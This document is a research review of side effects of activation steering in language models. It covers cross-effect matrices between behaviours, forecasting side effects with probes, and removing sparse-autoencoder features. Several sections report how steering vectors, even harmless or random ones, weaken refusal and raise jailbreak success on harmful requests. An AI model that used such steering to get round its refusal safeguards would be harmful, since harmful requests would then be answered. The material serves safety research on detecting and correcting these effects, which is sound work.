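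The researchers also tried conditional steering, which intervenes only when the prompt's activations resemble a chosen pattern. It removed refusal as effectively as steering without the KL limit, and its entanglement was close to that of steering with the limit. It did worse on bias, because the bias questions resembled the ordinary prompts used to set the threshold, and the intervention switched on too often. Even with conditional steering, steering Llama against intrinsic hallucination left it partly jailbroken, more biased and less accurate on moral dilemmas.

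Not all entanglement is harmful. PCA, for example, reduced Llama's hallucinations and improved some of its social behaviours. Siu and colleagues therefore also split the total into two parts:

entanglement² = harm² + benefit²

The harm term averages the squared changes for the worse, counting improvements as zero, and the benefit term does the reverse. Both terms have to leave out political views, since neither direction of change counts as an improvement.

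### Measuring every pair of behaviours

Safety goals are a small part of what people steer for, so Ong and colleagues chose 67 behaviours that also cover general assistance, coding, research, tutoring, customer support and creative writing. They used Gemma-3-4B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B, and computed each steering vector as a difference of means over about 50 pairs of prompts. They counted a vector as valid only if it reliably changed its target behaviour in the intended direction. 52 vectors passed in each Gemma model and 47 in Qwen. The study still measured the behaviours whose vectors failed.

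The researchers used 96 prompts from six sets, including coding problems, angry customer messages and borderline-harmful requests, because a behaviour can change only where it has a chance to appear. Empathy, for example, seldom appears in an answer about sorting a list. For each vector, they found the widest range of steering strengths at which the replies stayed coherent, with perplexity no more than 20% above normal and little repetition. They then sampled 20 replies per prompt, four at each of five strengths, for a total of about 128,000 replies per model.

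A judge model, Gemma-4-31B, rated every reply on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4. The researchers averaged the four possible ratings, weighted by the probability the judge gave each one, instead of using the single rating it would have printed. For example, if the probabilities of ratings 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2, the score is 2.8. This average can detect a shift too small to change the most likely rating.

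For each prompt they fitted a straight line through the scores at different strengths. With s for a reply's score, α for its steering strength and ᾱ for the average strength, the slope of that line is

slope = Σ(α − ᾱ)s / Σ(α − ᾱ)²

Suppose the steering strengths are −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, and the average scores for "gives examples" are 2.0, 2.1, 2.2, 2.3 and 2.4. The slope is 0.1 points per unit of strength. The average slope over the 96 prompts becomes one entry in a matrix with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one. The researchers call this the cross-effect matrix.

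Vectors differ in their range of usable strengths, so their slopes can't be compared directly. Multiplying a slope by the width of the vector's range gives the total change in score, here 0.1 × 4 = 0.4. That range runs from suppressing the behaviour to strengthening it, so a user who steers in only one direction should expect about half the reported change, if the line is a good fit.

A straight line fits well but not perfectly. A test for curvature rejected the straight line for 12–23% of groups of scores, compared with the 5% expected by chance, but allowing for a curve improved the fit only slightly.

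### Removing the noise

Even a vector with no side effects would produce some nonzero slopes by chance. To test each entry, Ong and colleagues compared the average slope with its variation across prompts:

t = average slope / (standard deviation of the slopes / √96)

For Gemma-3-4B this meant 3,432 tests, so a Bonferroni correction would have required a p-value below 0.000015.

The researchers instead used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the proportion of false alarms among the reported effects. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last rank k at which the p-value is no larger than 0.05 × k/3,432, and counts every result up to that rank as significant. On Gemma-3-4B, 1,124 entries passed, and on average at most about 56 of them should be false alarms. The researchers treated the entries that did not pass as zero.

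The matrix was also fairly repeatable. Versions built from two separate halves of the prompts had a rank correlation of 0.73 to 0.86. The range of steering strengths differs by model, so effect sizes in different columns of the table aren't strictly comparable.

| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid steering vectors | 52 | 52 | 47 |
| Share of pairs with a significant effect | 33% | 49% | 50% |
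| Median size of a significant effect (points) | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Share of significant effects above half a point | 7% | 23% | 22% |

A typical vector significantly changed between 22 and 33 other behaviours, though the number varied widely between vectors. On Gemma-3-4B, the vector for initiative affected 36 others, and the one for detecting harmful intent affected 9. The largest effect on that model came from a vector for explaining policies clearly, which raised initiative by 1.09 points.

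The median effect is modest, and it includes only detected effects. The smallest change the study could typically detect was 0.10 to 0.12 points, so it may have missed many weaker effects. Including them would raise the share of affected pairs and lower the median.

Random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. This suggests that the effects come from what the vectors encode rather than from disturbing the model in general. But the control covered just six pairs of direction and behaviour, with one random seed, which is too few to show how often a random direction has a larger effect. The tests across prompts are therefore better evidence that most of the reported effects are real.

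### One axis explains most of the variance

Many of these side effects reflect a single change in how elaborate the model's answers are. If each steering vector gets one number for how much more elaborate it makes the answers, and each measured behaviour gets one number for how strongly it responds to elaboration, multiplying the two gives a prediction for every entry in the matrix. With the best choice of numbers, these predictions account for about 64% of the variance in all three models. At the elaborate end of the scale, the model takes more initiative, gives more examples and builds up explanations step by step, while at the other end its answers are terse and punchy.

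The axis doesn't seem to come from the judge giving longer answers higher ratings on everything. Ong and colleagues found that changes in length explained at most 19% of the variance in effects. When they adjusted the scores for the usual relationship between length and rating, the axis explained even more of the variance, 71–76%. In the ratings of ordinary, unsteered replies, the strongest common factor explained only about 10%. Still, how far a vector pushes along the axis correlates strongly (0.93 or more) with how much it lengthens answers, so a user who sees replies getting longer has good reason to expect the rest of the pattern.

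The 64% figure can make side effects seem simpler than they are, because variance depends on squared values and the largest effects dominate it. By count, 43–50% of the significant effects lie mostly outside the axis, and at least 80% keep their sign when the axis is removed from the matrix. On the two Gemma models, the axis accounts for less than half of the squared effects on the four core safety behaviours. Keeping a steered model's answers at their usual length would leave many of those effects in place.

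The figure of a third to a half also depends on the 67 behaviours chosen. Many of them, such as examples, exercises, caveats and suggested next steps, are things a longer answer has more room for. The researchers checked one possible source of bias and found that pairs of behaviours that almost never occur together in ordinary text, such as opposites, were no more common among the significant effects than among all pairs. But a list with more entries on factual accuracy or political opinion would probably have produced a smaller dominant axis, and perhaps a different share of affected pairs.

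A fixed list of behaviours can also miss changes that nobody thought to test for. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (Cao, Lou and colleagues, 2026) found that steering vectors derived from one narrow task could make a model give harmful answers to many unrelated kinds of request.

Both studies suggest that some behaviours are easily disturbed regardless of what is steered. In the matrix, the behaviour measured explains 34–49% of the variation in the size of effects, while the behaviour steered explains 5–15%. Siu and colleagues similarly found that social behaviours changed under nearly every steering goal. Someone who can run only a few tests may do best to start with these easily disturbed behaviours, whatever the vector is for.

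### Can the judges be trusted, and do larger models behave alike?

Nearly all of the matrix depends on one judge model. A second judge from another family, Qwen-3.6-27B, rescored some of the replies, and its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the first judge's. This agreement rules out some quirks of a single model, but both models could misjudge "initiative" in the same way.

The comparison with human ratings was much less convincing. Without seeing the judge's scores, one of the researchers rated 20 replies for each of 15 important behaviours by correcting a language model's draft ratings. The rank correlation with the judge ranged from 0.30 to 1.00 and reached the preset standard of 0.70 for only four behaviours: detecting harmful intent, empathy, simplicity for beginners and use of analogies. Initiative and giving examples, which feature in most of the strongest effects, fell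 short. These correlations are imprecise because each is based on only 20 replies, but they leave real doubt about whether people would notice the largest reported changes.

In *SteeringSafety*, the quality of the judging also varies by behaviour. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), was 0.92 between people and the judge for refusal and 0.86 for extrinsic hallucination. Earlier work had found an average of only 0.71 for the tests of social behaviour, so the behaviours that seem most fragile are also among the hardest to judge. *SteeringSafety* advises treating those results as trends rather than precise measurements.

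No model in either study has more than 12 billion parameters, and the leading commercial models are probably far larger. There is no sign so far that side effects diminish with size. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of affected pairs rose from 33% at 4 billion parameters to 49% at 12 billion, and a more sensitive test doesn't explain the difference. Among Qwen models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, social behaviours were the most sensitive to the removal of refusal at every size. But these ranges are too narrow to support a reliable prediction for a model a hundred times larger.

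### Why similarity can't predict both directions

Steering towards one behaviour can strengthen a second, even when steering towards the second weakens the first. On Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model admit more uncertainty, but steering towards admitting uncertainty made it less thorough. Comparing the directions of the two steering vectors would not predict this, because if they are similar, adding either vector should strengthen both behaviours.

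No symmetric similarity score can predict both of these effects correctly, because the effects have opposite signs and the score gives the same prediction for each. Cosine similarity, for example, is the same for A and B as for B and A. If the effects are +0.3 and −0.3, any nonzero prediction has the wrong sign for one of them, and the prediction with the smallest squared error is zero, which is wrong for both. Rescaling the vectors doesn't help.

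The two effects in a pair had opposite signs in 18–26% of the pairs where both were significant (39 pairs on Gemma-3-4B, 95 on Gemma-3-12B and 53 on Qwen). These opposite signs don't look like noise. In a stricter test that required both effects to hold up together, all 39 pairs passed on Gemma-3-4B, as did 89 of the 90 that could be tested on Gemma-3-12B and 46 of the 53 on Qwen.

Most pairs agree in sign, so opposite signs can't be the only reason similarity predicts poorly. Plain cosine similarity explained about 6%, 1% and 19% of the variance in the three models. The best variant raised the first two figures to 22% and 23%, but the best variant differed between models, and identifying it requires the measurements the method was supposed to replace. Similarity to the refusal direction also failed to predict changes in refusal, although *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*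 (2026) attributes changes in vulnerability to jailbreaks to overlap with that direction.

### Forecasting side effects before steering

Ong and colleagues avoided the symmetry by representing the steered behaviour and the measured one in different ways. They still used a steering vector, v, for the steered behaviour. For the measured behaviour they trained a probe, r, a direction along which a later layer's activations best predict the judge's score on ordinary replies. The direction used to produce a behaviour needn't be the same as the one used to recognise it.

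Steering towards each of two behaviours can therefore change the other's reading in opposite directions. Suppose thoroughness has the steering vector (1, 0) and the probe (1, −1), and admitting uncertainty has the steering vector (0.6, 0.8) and the probe (0.5, 1). Each vector raises its own probe's reading, by 1 for thoroughness and 1.1 for admitting uncertainty. Steering towards thoroughness changes the reading for admitting uncertainty by 1 × 0.5 + 0 × 1 = +0.5. Steering towards admitting uncertainty changes the reading for thoroughness by 0.6 × 1 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.2. The cosine similarity of the two steering vectors is 0.6 whichever behaviour is steered.

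The vector enters the model four or five layers before the probe reads the activations, and the layers in between transform it. The researchers approximated this with a matrix W, fitted on ordinary replies to predict the later activation from the earlier one. The forecast is

predicted effect = (Wv)·r

Fitting W and the probes took 1,288 to 2,039 unsteered replies per model, compared with about 128,000 steered replies for the full matrix. The forecast also works for behaviours without a valid steering vector, since it requires only a probe for them.

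To test the predictions, the researchers held out each steered behaviour in turn and ranked its predicted effects on the measured behaviours their probes could reliably recognise. The table shows the average rank correlation between the predicted and measured effects.

| Prediction based on | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Probe without W, v·r | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
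| Forecast, (Wv)·r | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Measured effects of the most similar vector | 0.47 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Estimated limit set by measurement noise | 0.83 | 0.89 | 0.91 |

On the Gemma models, using a probe gave most of the improvement and W gave the rest. On Qwen, all of the improvement came from W. The forecast is still far from the limit set by noise. Most of the remaining error seems to come from the probes, because replacing Wv with the actual change in activations after steering noticeably improved the forecast only on Gemma-3-12B. The probes were trained on ordinary activations, and steering may produce activations unlike those.

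The headline result is that, among the tenth of pairs with the largest predicted effects, the forecast correctly predicted whether the behaviour would increase or decrease in 68%, 78% and 71% of cases. Always guessing the more common direction was right in 50–58%. Cosine similarity was right in 66%, 75% and 67% of its own top tenth, and the difference was within the margin of error on every model. The forecast ranks effects better and covers more behaviours, but nobody has shown that it predicts direction better.

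The forecast also misses most of the large effects. The top tenth of its predictions contained only 18–23% of the largest tenth of measured effects, about twice what chance would give, though it got the sign right for at least 90% of those it caught. Ranking behaviours by how much they had moved under other vectors was better at finding large effects. Of the five behaviours this ranked highest for each vector, 42–54% were among the largest effects, compared with 25–34% for the forecast. The ranking requires past steering experiments on the same model. Where those exist, an even simpler first step, judging by the table, is to look up what the most similar vector did.

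## Does steering towards a harmless trait weaken refusal?

Steering towards a harmless trait often weakens refusal. In published tests, steering has made models answer harmful requests more often, even when the vector represented something as harmless as an output format. The increases range from a few percentage points to more than fifty, and the largest usually involve both steering and a jailbreak prompt. Researchers disagree about the cause, and in particular about whether the effect can be predicted from a vector's geometry.

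### Steering against unnecessary refusals

Goyal and Daumé steered four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters to stop refusing innocent questions. To keep the models refusing harmful requests, they included such refusals in the examples used to build each vector and chose the steering strength that best separated innocent questions from harmful ones on validation prompts.

The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B, steered with a difference of means. Llama Guard 2, a model trained to detect harmful content, scored the replies for harmfulness, and safety is 1 minus that score.

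| Test | Before steering | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Answers innocent questions that sound harmful | 0.84 | +0.08 |
| Answers a harder set of such questions | 0.43 | +0.15 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 0.55 | −0.07 |
| Maths problems (GSM8K) | 0.45 | +0.05 |
| Safety on harmful requests | 0.97 | −0.04 |
| Safety on harmful requests with jailbreak prompts | 0.55 | −0.28 |

Like the MMLU drop, the changes in maths and ordinary safety were not statistically significant. But safety under jailbreak prompts fell by half, from 0.55 to 0.27. It fell in all 20 combinations of model and steering method, by between 0.05 and 0.30. Results were similar when the examples used to build the vector left out refusals of harmful requests, so including those refusals offered little protection.

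Goyal and Daumé suggest an explanation based on Qwen2.5-7B's activations. Harmful requests with jailbreak prompts produced activations close to those of harmless requests, so a vector that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests would also affect the jailbreak requests. Their evidence is a two-dimensional projection of one layer, which is suggestive but can't establish the cause.

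The contrast between the last two rows also depends on how often the model replied safely before steering. If we read the safety score as the probability of a safe reply, steering cut the odds of a safe reply from about 32:1 to 13:1 on ordinary harmful requests, a factor of 2.4. With jailbreak prompts, it cut them from 1.2:1 to 0.37:1, a factor of 3.3. The two factors are fairly close, though the first is imprecise because unsafe replies were rare. Steering may weaken refusal almost as much on ordinary requests, but few replies change because the model was so likely to refuse them to begin with. This side effect is therefore hard to detect in a model that refuses nearly everything in a test.

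### Vectors that have nothing to do with refusal

Goyal and Daumé were steering refusal itself, so some loss of safety was perhaps unsurprising. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) compared a vector for answering in JSON, a structured data format, with one for complying with ordinary requests. They derived both vectors from harmless instructions alone, then gave three steered models 400 harmful requests, at first without any jailbreak prompt.

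The compliance vector raised the share of harmful replies from 2% to 38.5% in Llama-3-8B. The JSON vector raised it from 0% to 11.5% in Llama-2-7B, and raised the share of valid JSON in that model's answers to formatting requests from 61% to 74%. An automated jailbreak method succeeded against Llama-2-7B 77% of the time without steering, 95% with compliance steering and 89% with JSON steering.

The measured size of these effects depends heavily on which classifier judges the responses. On a different set of harmful requests, compliance steering lowered Llama-3-8B's refusal rate from 25% to 11% according to one classifier, a drop of 14 points, and from 86% to 30% according to another, a drop of 56 points. JSON steering lowered this model's refusal rate by only 2 or 3 points according to both classifiers.

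Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, steered models in random directions. Without steering, the models refused all 100 harmful requests in the test. On average, a random direction led Llama-3.1-8B to answer 4.6% of them and Qwen2.5-7B to answer 3.8%. Steering at the strength used for Llama lowered its MMLU accuracy by less than 1%. The judge counted incoherent replies as safe. People who checked 100 replies it had labelled harmful agreed with 94 of the labels.

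SAE features with innocuous labels, such as "brand identity", weakened refusal about as much as random directions did. A thousand of them averaged 4.6% on Llama, the same as the random directions, though the researchers applied them at a different layer. In a test with one request and matched conditions, SAE features were 1 to 4 points worse than random directions. A harmless label therefore doesn't guarantee that a feature is safe to steer with. But since random directions do nearly as much harm, the concept of brand identity probably doesn't cause most of the damage from a "brand identity" feature.

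Some features were much more dangerous than others. The worst produced harmful replies to 35 of the 100 requests, while 183 of the 1,000 features produced none. The average was 4.6 harmful replies per feature, so if all features had been equally dangerous and their successes independent, only about 1% would have produced none. The variation between features is therefore real, and a theory could try to explain it, even though Korznikov and colleagues found that success on one category of request poorly predicted success on another.

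### Overlap with the refusal direction

According to the leading theory, steering towards another trait should weaken refusal if the trait's steering vector points partly against the refusal direction. This is a direction in activation space that strongly influences whether a model refuses. Adding it makes refusal more likely, and ablating it makes refusal less likely.

*Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* tests this with nine trait vectors, including sycophancy, openness and self-awareness, on six models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. Steering changed the success rate of jailbreak prompts by as much as 57 points upwards and 50 downwards. Without jailbreak prompts, the changes were usually below 15 points. The researchers summarised each vector's effect as a slope:

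slope = (S(1.5) − S(−1.5))/3

Here S(α) is the percentage of harmful replies at steering strength α. With one type of jailbreak prompt, the vector's cosine similarity to the refusal direction explained at least 85% of the slope's variance in five of the six models, but only 2% in the smallest, Qwen2.5-3B. That exception may be specific to that type of prompt, since similarity explained 88% of the variance in the same model with another type and 66% with no jailbreak prompt.

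With only nine vectors per model, the correlations are imprecise. A typical correlation of −0.93 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.70 to −0.99. The vectors also form two groups, one pointing with the refusal direction and one against it, so the strong correlations may mostly reflect the difference between the groups. Even so, such a consistent pattern is unlikely to be due to chance.

To test whether the overlap causes the effect, the researchers removed it from each vector before steering, using the same subtraction that directional ablation applies to activations. This reduced the average change in harmful replies by only 11–25%, depending on the model, so the overlap seems to cause some of the effect but not most of it.

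Both results can be true. Suppose a fifth of every vector's effect comes from its overlap with the refusal direction and the rest from another component, and the two always rise and fall together. The overlap would then predict the effect perfectly, but removing it would eliminate only a fifth of the effect. The researchers suggest that refusal depends on several directions, and they removed only one. They also note that later layers could recreate the component they removed.

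Goyal and Daumé found similar evidence with one method, which makes the direction for unnecessary refusals perpendicular to the one for justified refusals, then ablates the result. On Llama-3.1-8B, safety under jailbreak prompts still fell by 0.25, compared with 0.28 for the difference-of-means method. On the other three models, it fell by 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.15 or 0.16. The comparison is imperfect because the first method ablates a direction and the second adds one.

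Other findings count against the theory. Ong and colleagues compared 26 vectors on Gemma-3-4B. The correlation between a vector's similarity to the refusal direction and the measured change in refusal was 0.01, 0.24 or 0.05, depending on the version of the analysis. Korznikov and colleagues found an average cosine similarity of just 0.027 between their 30 most harmful SAE features and the refusal direction. At the strength they used, steering with such a feature pushes an activation along the refusal direction by about 2% of the activation's length. They didn't report the same figure for harmless features, so we can't tell from their test whether small differences in overlap matter.

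### Can the findings be reconciled?

Part of the disagreement may come from how the studies measure harm. The slope in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* is based on the difference between the effects of adding and subtracting a vector, so it is zero if both weaken refusal equally, no matter by how much.

Steering towards a harmless trait can weaken refusal. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, steered three models with vectors for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), power-seeking and self-awareness. With one type of jailbreak prompt, adding the vectors to Qwen2.5-7B raised harmful replies by an average of 19.6 points, and subtracting them lowered harmful replies by 17.1, roughly as the overlap theory predicts. On Llama-3.1-8B, both adding and subtracting the vectors raised harmful replies, by 29.9 and 23.6 points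 respectively. At the largest steering strength, Llama gave more harmful replies in both directions in five of the seven test conditions.

Steering may therefore affect refusal in two ways. The first effect depends on the vector's direction, and overlap with the refusal direction predicts it well, at least for some sets of vectors. The second is a general disturbance that weakens refusal whichever way the vector points. Random vectors should mainly show the second effect, because they are as likely to point one way as the opposite way. This would explain why random directions can weaken refusal in Korznikov's experiments even though overlap explains most of the variance in the slopes.

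It doesn't explain the negative result from Ong and colleagues, who also measured slopes. Their prompts are a more likely reason. Only 16 of the 96 were borderline-harmful requests, and some of those were innocent questions. None of the tests measured resistance to jailbreaks. Suppose a vector turned a tenth of the replies to those 16 prompts from full refusal into full compliance, a change of 3 points each on the judge's scale. The average over all 96 prompts would change by 0.1 × 3 × 16/96 = 0.05 points, about half the smallest change the study could typically detect. In a test made up entirely of harmful requests, the same vector would raise the share of harmful replies by 10 percentage points.

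The models and steering strengths differ too. Ong and colleagues ran this check on a single 4-billion-parameter model. In the Qwen family, the link between overlap and jailbreak success grew steeper from 7 to 32 billion parameters, so it may be weak in small models. Ong and colleagues also limited steering to strengths at which replies stayed coherent, while Korznikov and colleagues added vectors half to three quarters as long as a typical activation. A random vector that large seems more likely to disturb the model in general.

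With 26 vectors, a measured correlation of 0.24 is compatible with a true value from about −0.16 to 0.57. A modest relationship on Gemma-3-4B is therefore possible, but not one that explains 85% of the variance. Nobody has yet settled the question by testing the same vectors on the same models, in both directions, with both ordinary and jailbreak prompts. For now, there is reason to suspect a vector that points clearly against the refusal direction, but low overlap with that direction is not evidence that a vector is safe.

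### Removing the safety cost

Several results from 2026 suggest that users of steering can get the intended effect while avoiding much of the weakening of refusal.

Xiong and colleagues built the compliance vector from harmless requests paired with compliant answers and harmful requests paired with refusals. On Llama-3-8B, the share of harmful replies was 5% with this vector, compared with 36% with the original vector and 4% for the unsteered model in that experiment. Under an automated jailbreak method, the shares were 76%, 93% and 73% respectively. But the test could hardly show whether the new vector still made the model more willing to answer harmless requests, because the unsteered model refused only 2 of 100 and the new vector reduced this to 1.

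Li and Kasneci provide stronger evidence. Li and Kasneci had both worked on *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, and they now replaced its fixed refusal direction with one learned separately for each steering vector. Their method finds a direction to remove from the vector by balancing three goals:

- On harmful requests, words typical of a refusal should stay at least as likely as in the unsteered model.
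- On prompts that bring out the target trait, the output should stay close to that of the original steered model, as measured by KL divergence.
- On harmless requests, those refusal words should not become more likely than in the unsteered model.

The method optimises the first goal and treats the other two as limits. If the search exceeds a limit, the method automatically gives that limit more weight.

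The table shows the percentage of harmful replies, averaged over three traits and seven conditions (one without jailbreak prompts and six with different types of jailbreak prompt). The worst single result is in brackets.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 24.5 (43.5) | 9.0 (20.6) | 1.5 (4.7) |
| Original steering vector | 35.0 (63.5) | 26.8 (59.5) | 12.5 (51.2) |
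| Refusal direction removed | 33.6 (61.4) | 18.8 (35.9) | 10.8 (51.4) |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7 (29.5) | 7.5 (20.3) | 2.3 (8.3) |

Removing the standard refusal direction reversed 13% of the average increase on Qwen2.5-7B, 45% on Qwen2.5-14B and 15% on Llama. Removing the learned direction reversed 93% of it on Llama and more than 100% on the Qwen models. The improvement extended to three types of jailbreak prompt that were not used to learn the direction.

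The corrected vectors largely kept their intended effect. A judge model scored how strongly replies showed the target trait, and by this measure the vectors produced on average 105% of the original change on Qwen2.5-7B, 88% on Qwen2.5-14B and 113% on Llama. The weakest result, about 75%, came from adding the vectors to Qwen2.5-14B. Refusals of ordinary harmless requests did not increase noticeably. On harmless questions chosen to sound dangerous, the refusal rate was at most 3.2 points above the unsteered model's.

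Both limits were needed. For the corrigibility vector on Llama, removing the limit on unnecessary refusals raised the refusal rate on harmless questions by 13 points. Removing the limit on changes to the intended effect instead made the model less corrigible than it had been before steering. Removing both raised the refusal rate on harmless questions by 50 points. The component that weakens refusal therefore lies close to components that matter for other things, and a search without these limits will remove those as well. On Qwen2.5-7B, removing a second direction from the power-seeking vector lowered harmful replies by only 2 more points and more than halved the intended effect.

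Some of the improvement must also come from a new effect that strengthens refusal. Removing a harmful component should only return the model to its unsteered level of safety, but both Qwen models became safer than that. On Qwen2.5-7B, the corrected vectors reduced harmful replies under five of the six types of jailbreak prompt, whether the vectors were added or subtracted. The method's first goal encourages this effect, because the score keeps improving as refusal words become more likely than in the unsteered model.

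The parts of a single steering vector can affect refusal very differently. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) splits steering vectors into two parts and applies each with its sign reversed, to see how far it weakens refusal. On Llama-3.1-8B, the whole vector led to full or partial compliance with 33 of 100 harmful requests. One part alone led to compliance with none, and the other with 40. The difference between the two parts is far too large to be chance, but the whole vector and the stronger part differ by only seven replies.

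## How cleanly can a sparse autoencoder feature be removed?

Since the parts of a steering vector can affect refusal so differently, it would help to remove one part of an activation at a time. Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features should make this possible, but removing one is seldom clean. An SAE often spreads one concept over several features, and removing some features that closely resemble a concept has no effect.

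### Keeping the autoencoder's errors out of the result

To subtract only one feature's contribution, researchers encode the activation h, set that feature's value to zero, decode the edited list and add back the reconstruction error, h − ĥ:

h′ = decode(f with feature j set to zero) + (h − ĥ)

Suppose the activation is (10, 4) and the SAE reconstructs it as (9, 5), so the error is (1, −1). The feature to remove has value 3 and direction (1, 0), so it contributes (3, 0). Decoding without it gives (6, 5), and adding back the error gives (7, 4), which is the original activation minus the feature's contribution. If the error were not added back, the model would continue from (6, 5). The first number would then have fallen by 4 instead of 3, and the second would have risen by 1 even though the feature contributes nothing to it.

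The usual measure of reconstruction quality, "loss recovered", can make this extra damage look negligible. Replacing the activation with zeros raises the model's loss, and loss recovered is the fraction of that rise avoided by using the SAE's reconstruction instead. If the normal loss is 3.0, the loss with the reconstruction 3.2 and the loss with zeros 9.0, the SAE recovers (9.0 − 3.2)/(9.0 − 3.0), or 97%. But the reconstruction still raises the loss by 0.2, which means 22% higher perplexity even with no feature removed.

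*SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of eight tests for SAEs, adds the SAE's reconstruction error back in several ablation tests. It leaves the error out of a test that transfers facts from one city to another, because including it often lowered the score by about 0.02. This may be because the error still contains information about the original city.

Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, use another solution in some experiments. They compare the model's output when it runs on the full reconstruction with its output when it runs on the reconstruction without the feature. The SAE's error is missing from both runs, so it can't account for the difference between them. However, both runs replace the model's own activation with a reconstruction, so later layers may respond to the feature's removal differently than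 they would in a normal run.

### Concepts that don't match features

Training pushes an SAE to keep few features active, which can make it divide concepts in strange ways. Every pig is a mammal, so activating both a "pig" feature and a "mammal" feature is redundant. The SAE can activate one feature instead of two by learning "pig" and "mammals except pigs". Removing "mammals except pigs" then preserves the information that a pig is a mammal, while removing "pig" also removes that information. Karvonen and colleagues call this problem feature absorption and give the example of a feature for words starting with S that might be active on 95% of such words and miss the rest for no apparent reason.

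A larger SAE doesn't solve the problem. When Karvonen and colleagues increased the number of features from about 4,000 to 65,000, reconstruction improved, but absorption got worse and most types of SAE separated concepts less well. The exception was the Matryoshka SAE, which learns broad and narrow features together. It separated concepts best despite slightly worse reconstruction. Good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that removal will be clean.

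One concept can involve thousands of features. Hoang and colleagues trained a mask to select the features needed to change which country Gemma-2-2B places a city in. It selected 12,900 of about 65,000 features in one SAE and 2,828 in another of the same size. The difference suggests that the number of features depends as much on the SAE as on the model.

One feature can also correspond to several concepts. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, estimated directions for 83 concepts in GPT-2 small and looked for the SAE feature closest to each. The same feature was closest to eight of them, including astronomy, cryptography and law. Some of these matches were weak, with cosine similarities as low as 0.30, so the feature may not represent all eight. But a researcher who removed the feature closest to "law" would have little basis for calling the effect specific to law.

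### Changing one fact and leaving the others alone

Testing specificity requires a list of things that should stay the same. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024) built such lists in *RAVEL* for cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. To test a feature for "continent", they copy its value from the model's run on a text about Tokyo into its run on a text about Paris. The model should then output Asia as the continent of Paris, but still output French as the language spoken there.

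The Cause score is the share of swaps that change the target attribute as intended, and the Iso score is the share that leave another attribute unchanged, averaged over the other attributes. The overall score is their ordinary average:

Disentangle = (Cause + Iso)/2

This average overstates how well weak interventions work. The test mostly uses prompts that the model answers correctly, so an intervention that did nothing would score about 0% for Cause and 100% for Iso, which averages to 50%. Reporting the two scores separately avoids this problem.

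The table shows overall scores on Llama2-7B, in percent, for entities and prompt templates that Huang and colleagues held out of training. Multi-task DAS is distributed alignment search trained to change the target attribute and leave the others unchanged.

| What the researchers swap | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| The whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| SAE features | 48.6 | 46.8 |
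| Neurons chosen by a trained mask | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| A DAS subspace | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| A multi-task DAS subspace | 60.1 | 65.6 |

The SAE scored slightly worse than doing nothing would have, but it had two disadvantages. Huang and colleagues chose its features with a classifier that recognises the attribute, while the three methods below it in the table trained directly on the results of swaps. Their SAE was also early and fairly small. Karvonen and colleagues later ran RAVEL on Gemma-2-2B with newer SAEs and a trained mask. They again used a form of multi-task DAS as the standard to aim for, which scored 87%, but they tested on cities and laureates that the model knew well, so this score isn't comparable with those in the table.

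Some failures come from the model itself. All five supervised methods that Huang and colleagues tried had trouble separating a city's country from its language, and its latitude from its longitude. Language and continent were easier to separate. For the country feature that multi-task DAS found, the Iso score rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16, so a poor score at one layer doesn't show that the attributes are inseparable throughout the model.

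*MIB* (2025), another benchmark, tests intermediate steps of a calculation in a similar way. In 17 + 25, the ones column carries a 1, while in 30 + 47 it carries nothing. Copying only the carry from the second sum into the first should change the model's answer from 42 to 32. For multiple-choice questions, one target is the position of the correct answer. Copying the position from another question should make the model give the label at that position in the original question, so a swap that also copies the answer itself produces the wrong label.

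The table shows the percentage of swaps that produced the predicted output, averaged over layers. In the last three rows, a trained mask determined which neurons, principal components or SAE features to swap.

| Method | Answer position, Gemma-2 | Answer position, Llama-3.1 | Carry, Gemma-2 | Carry, Llama-3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 76 | 74 | 31 | 54 |
| Neurons | 63 | 69 | 33 | 47 |
| Principal components | 64 | 72 | 32 | 37 |
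| SAE features | 54 | 55 | 32 | 38 |

SAE features never did better than plain neurons here, even though both used the same kind of mask. This is stronger evidence against SAEs than the original RAVEL result. The low scores for the carry are harder to interpret, because Gemma may not add numbers by carrying, and if it doesn't, no method could find that step.

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that methods using nonlinear transformations substantially improved results on this part of MIB. However, a more flexible method can also more easily learn to force the predicted output, so a better score doesn't guarantee a cleaner feature.

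### Removing a profession or a field of knowledge

RAVEL and this part of MIB swap values. Two of the tests in *SAEBench* suppress features instead. The first, targeted probe perturbation, uses probes trained on the model's activations to recognise classes, such as professions in short biographies. For each profession, Karvonen and colleagues remove the most relevant SAE features, usually 20, and measure how every probe's accuracy changes:

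score = average fall for the targeted probe − average fall for the other probes

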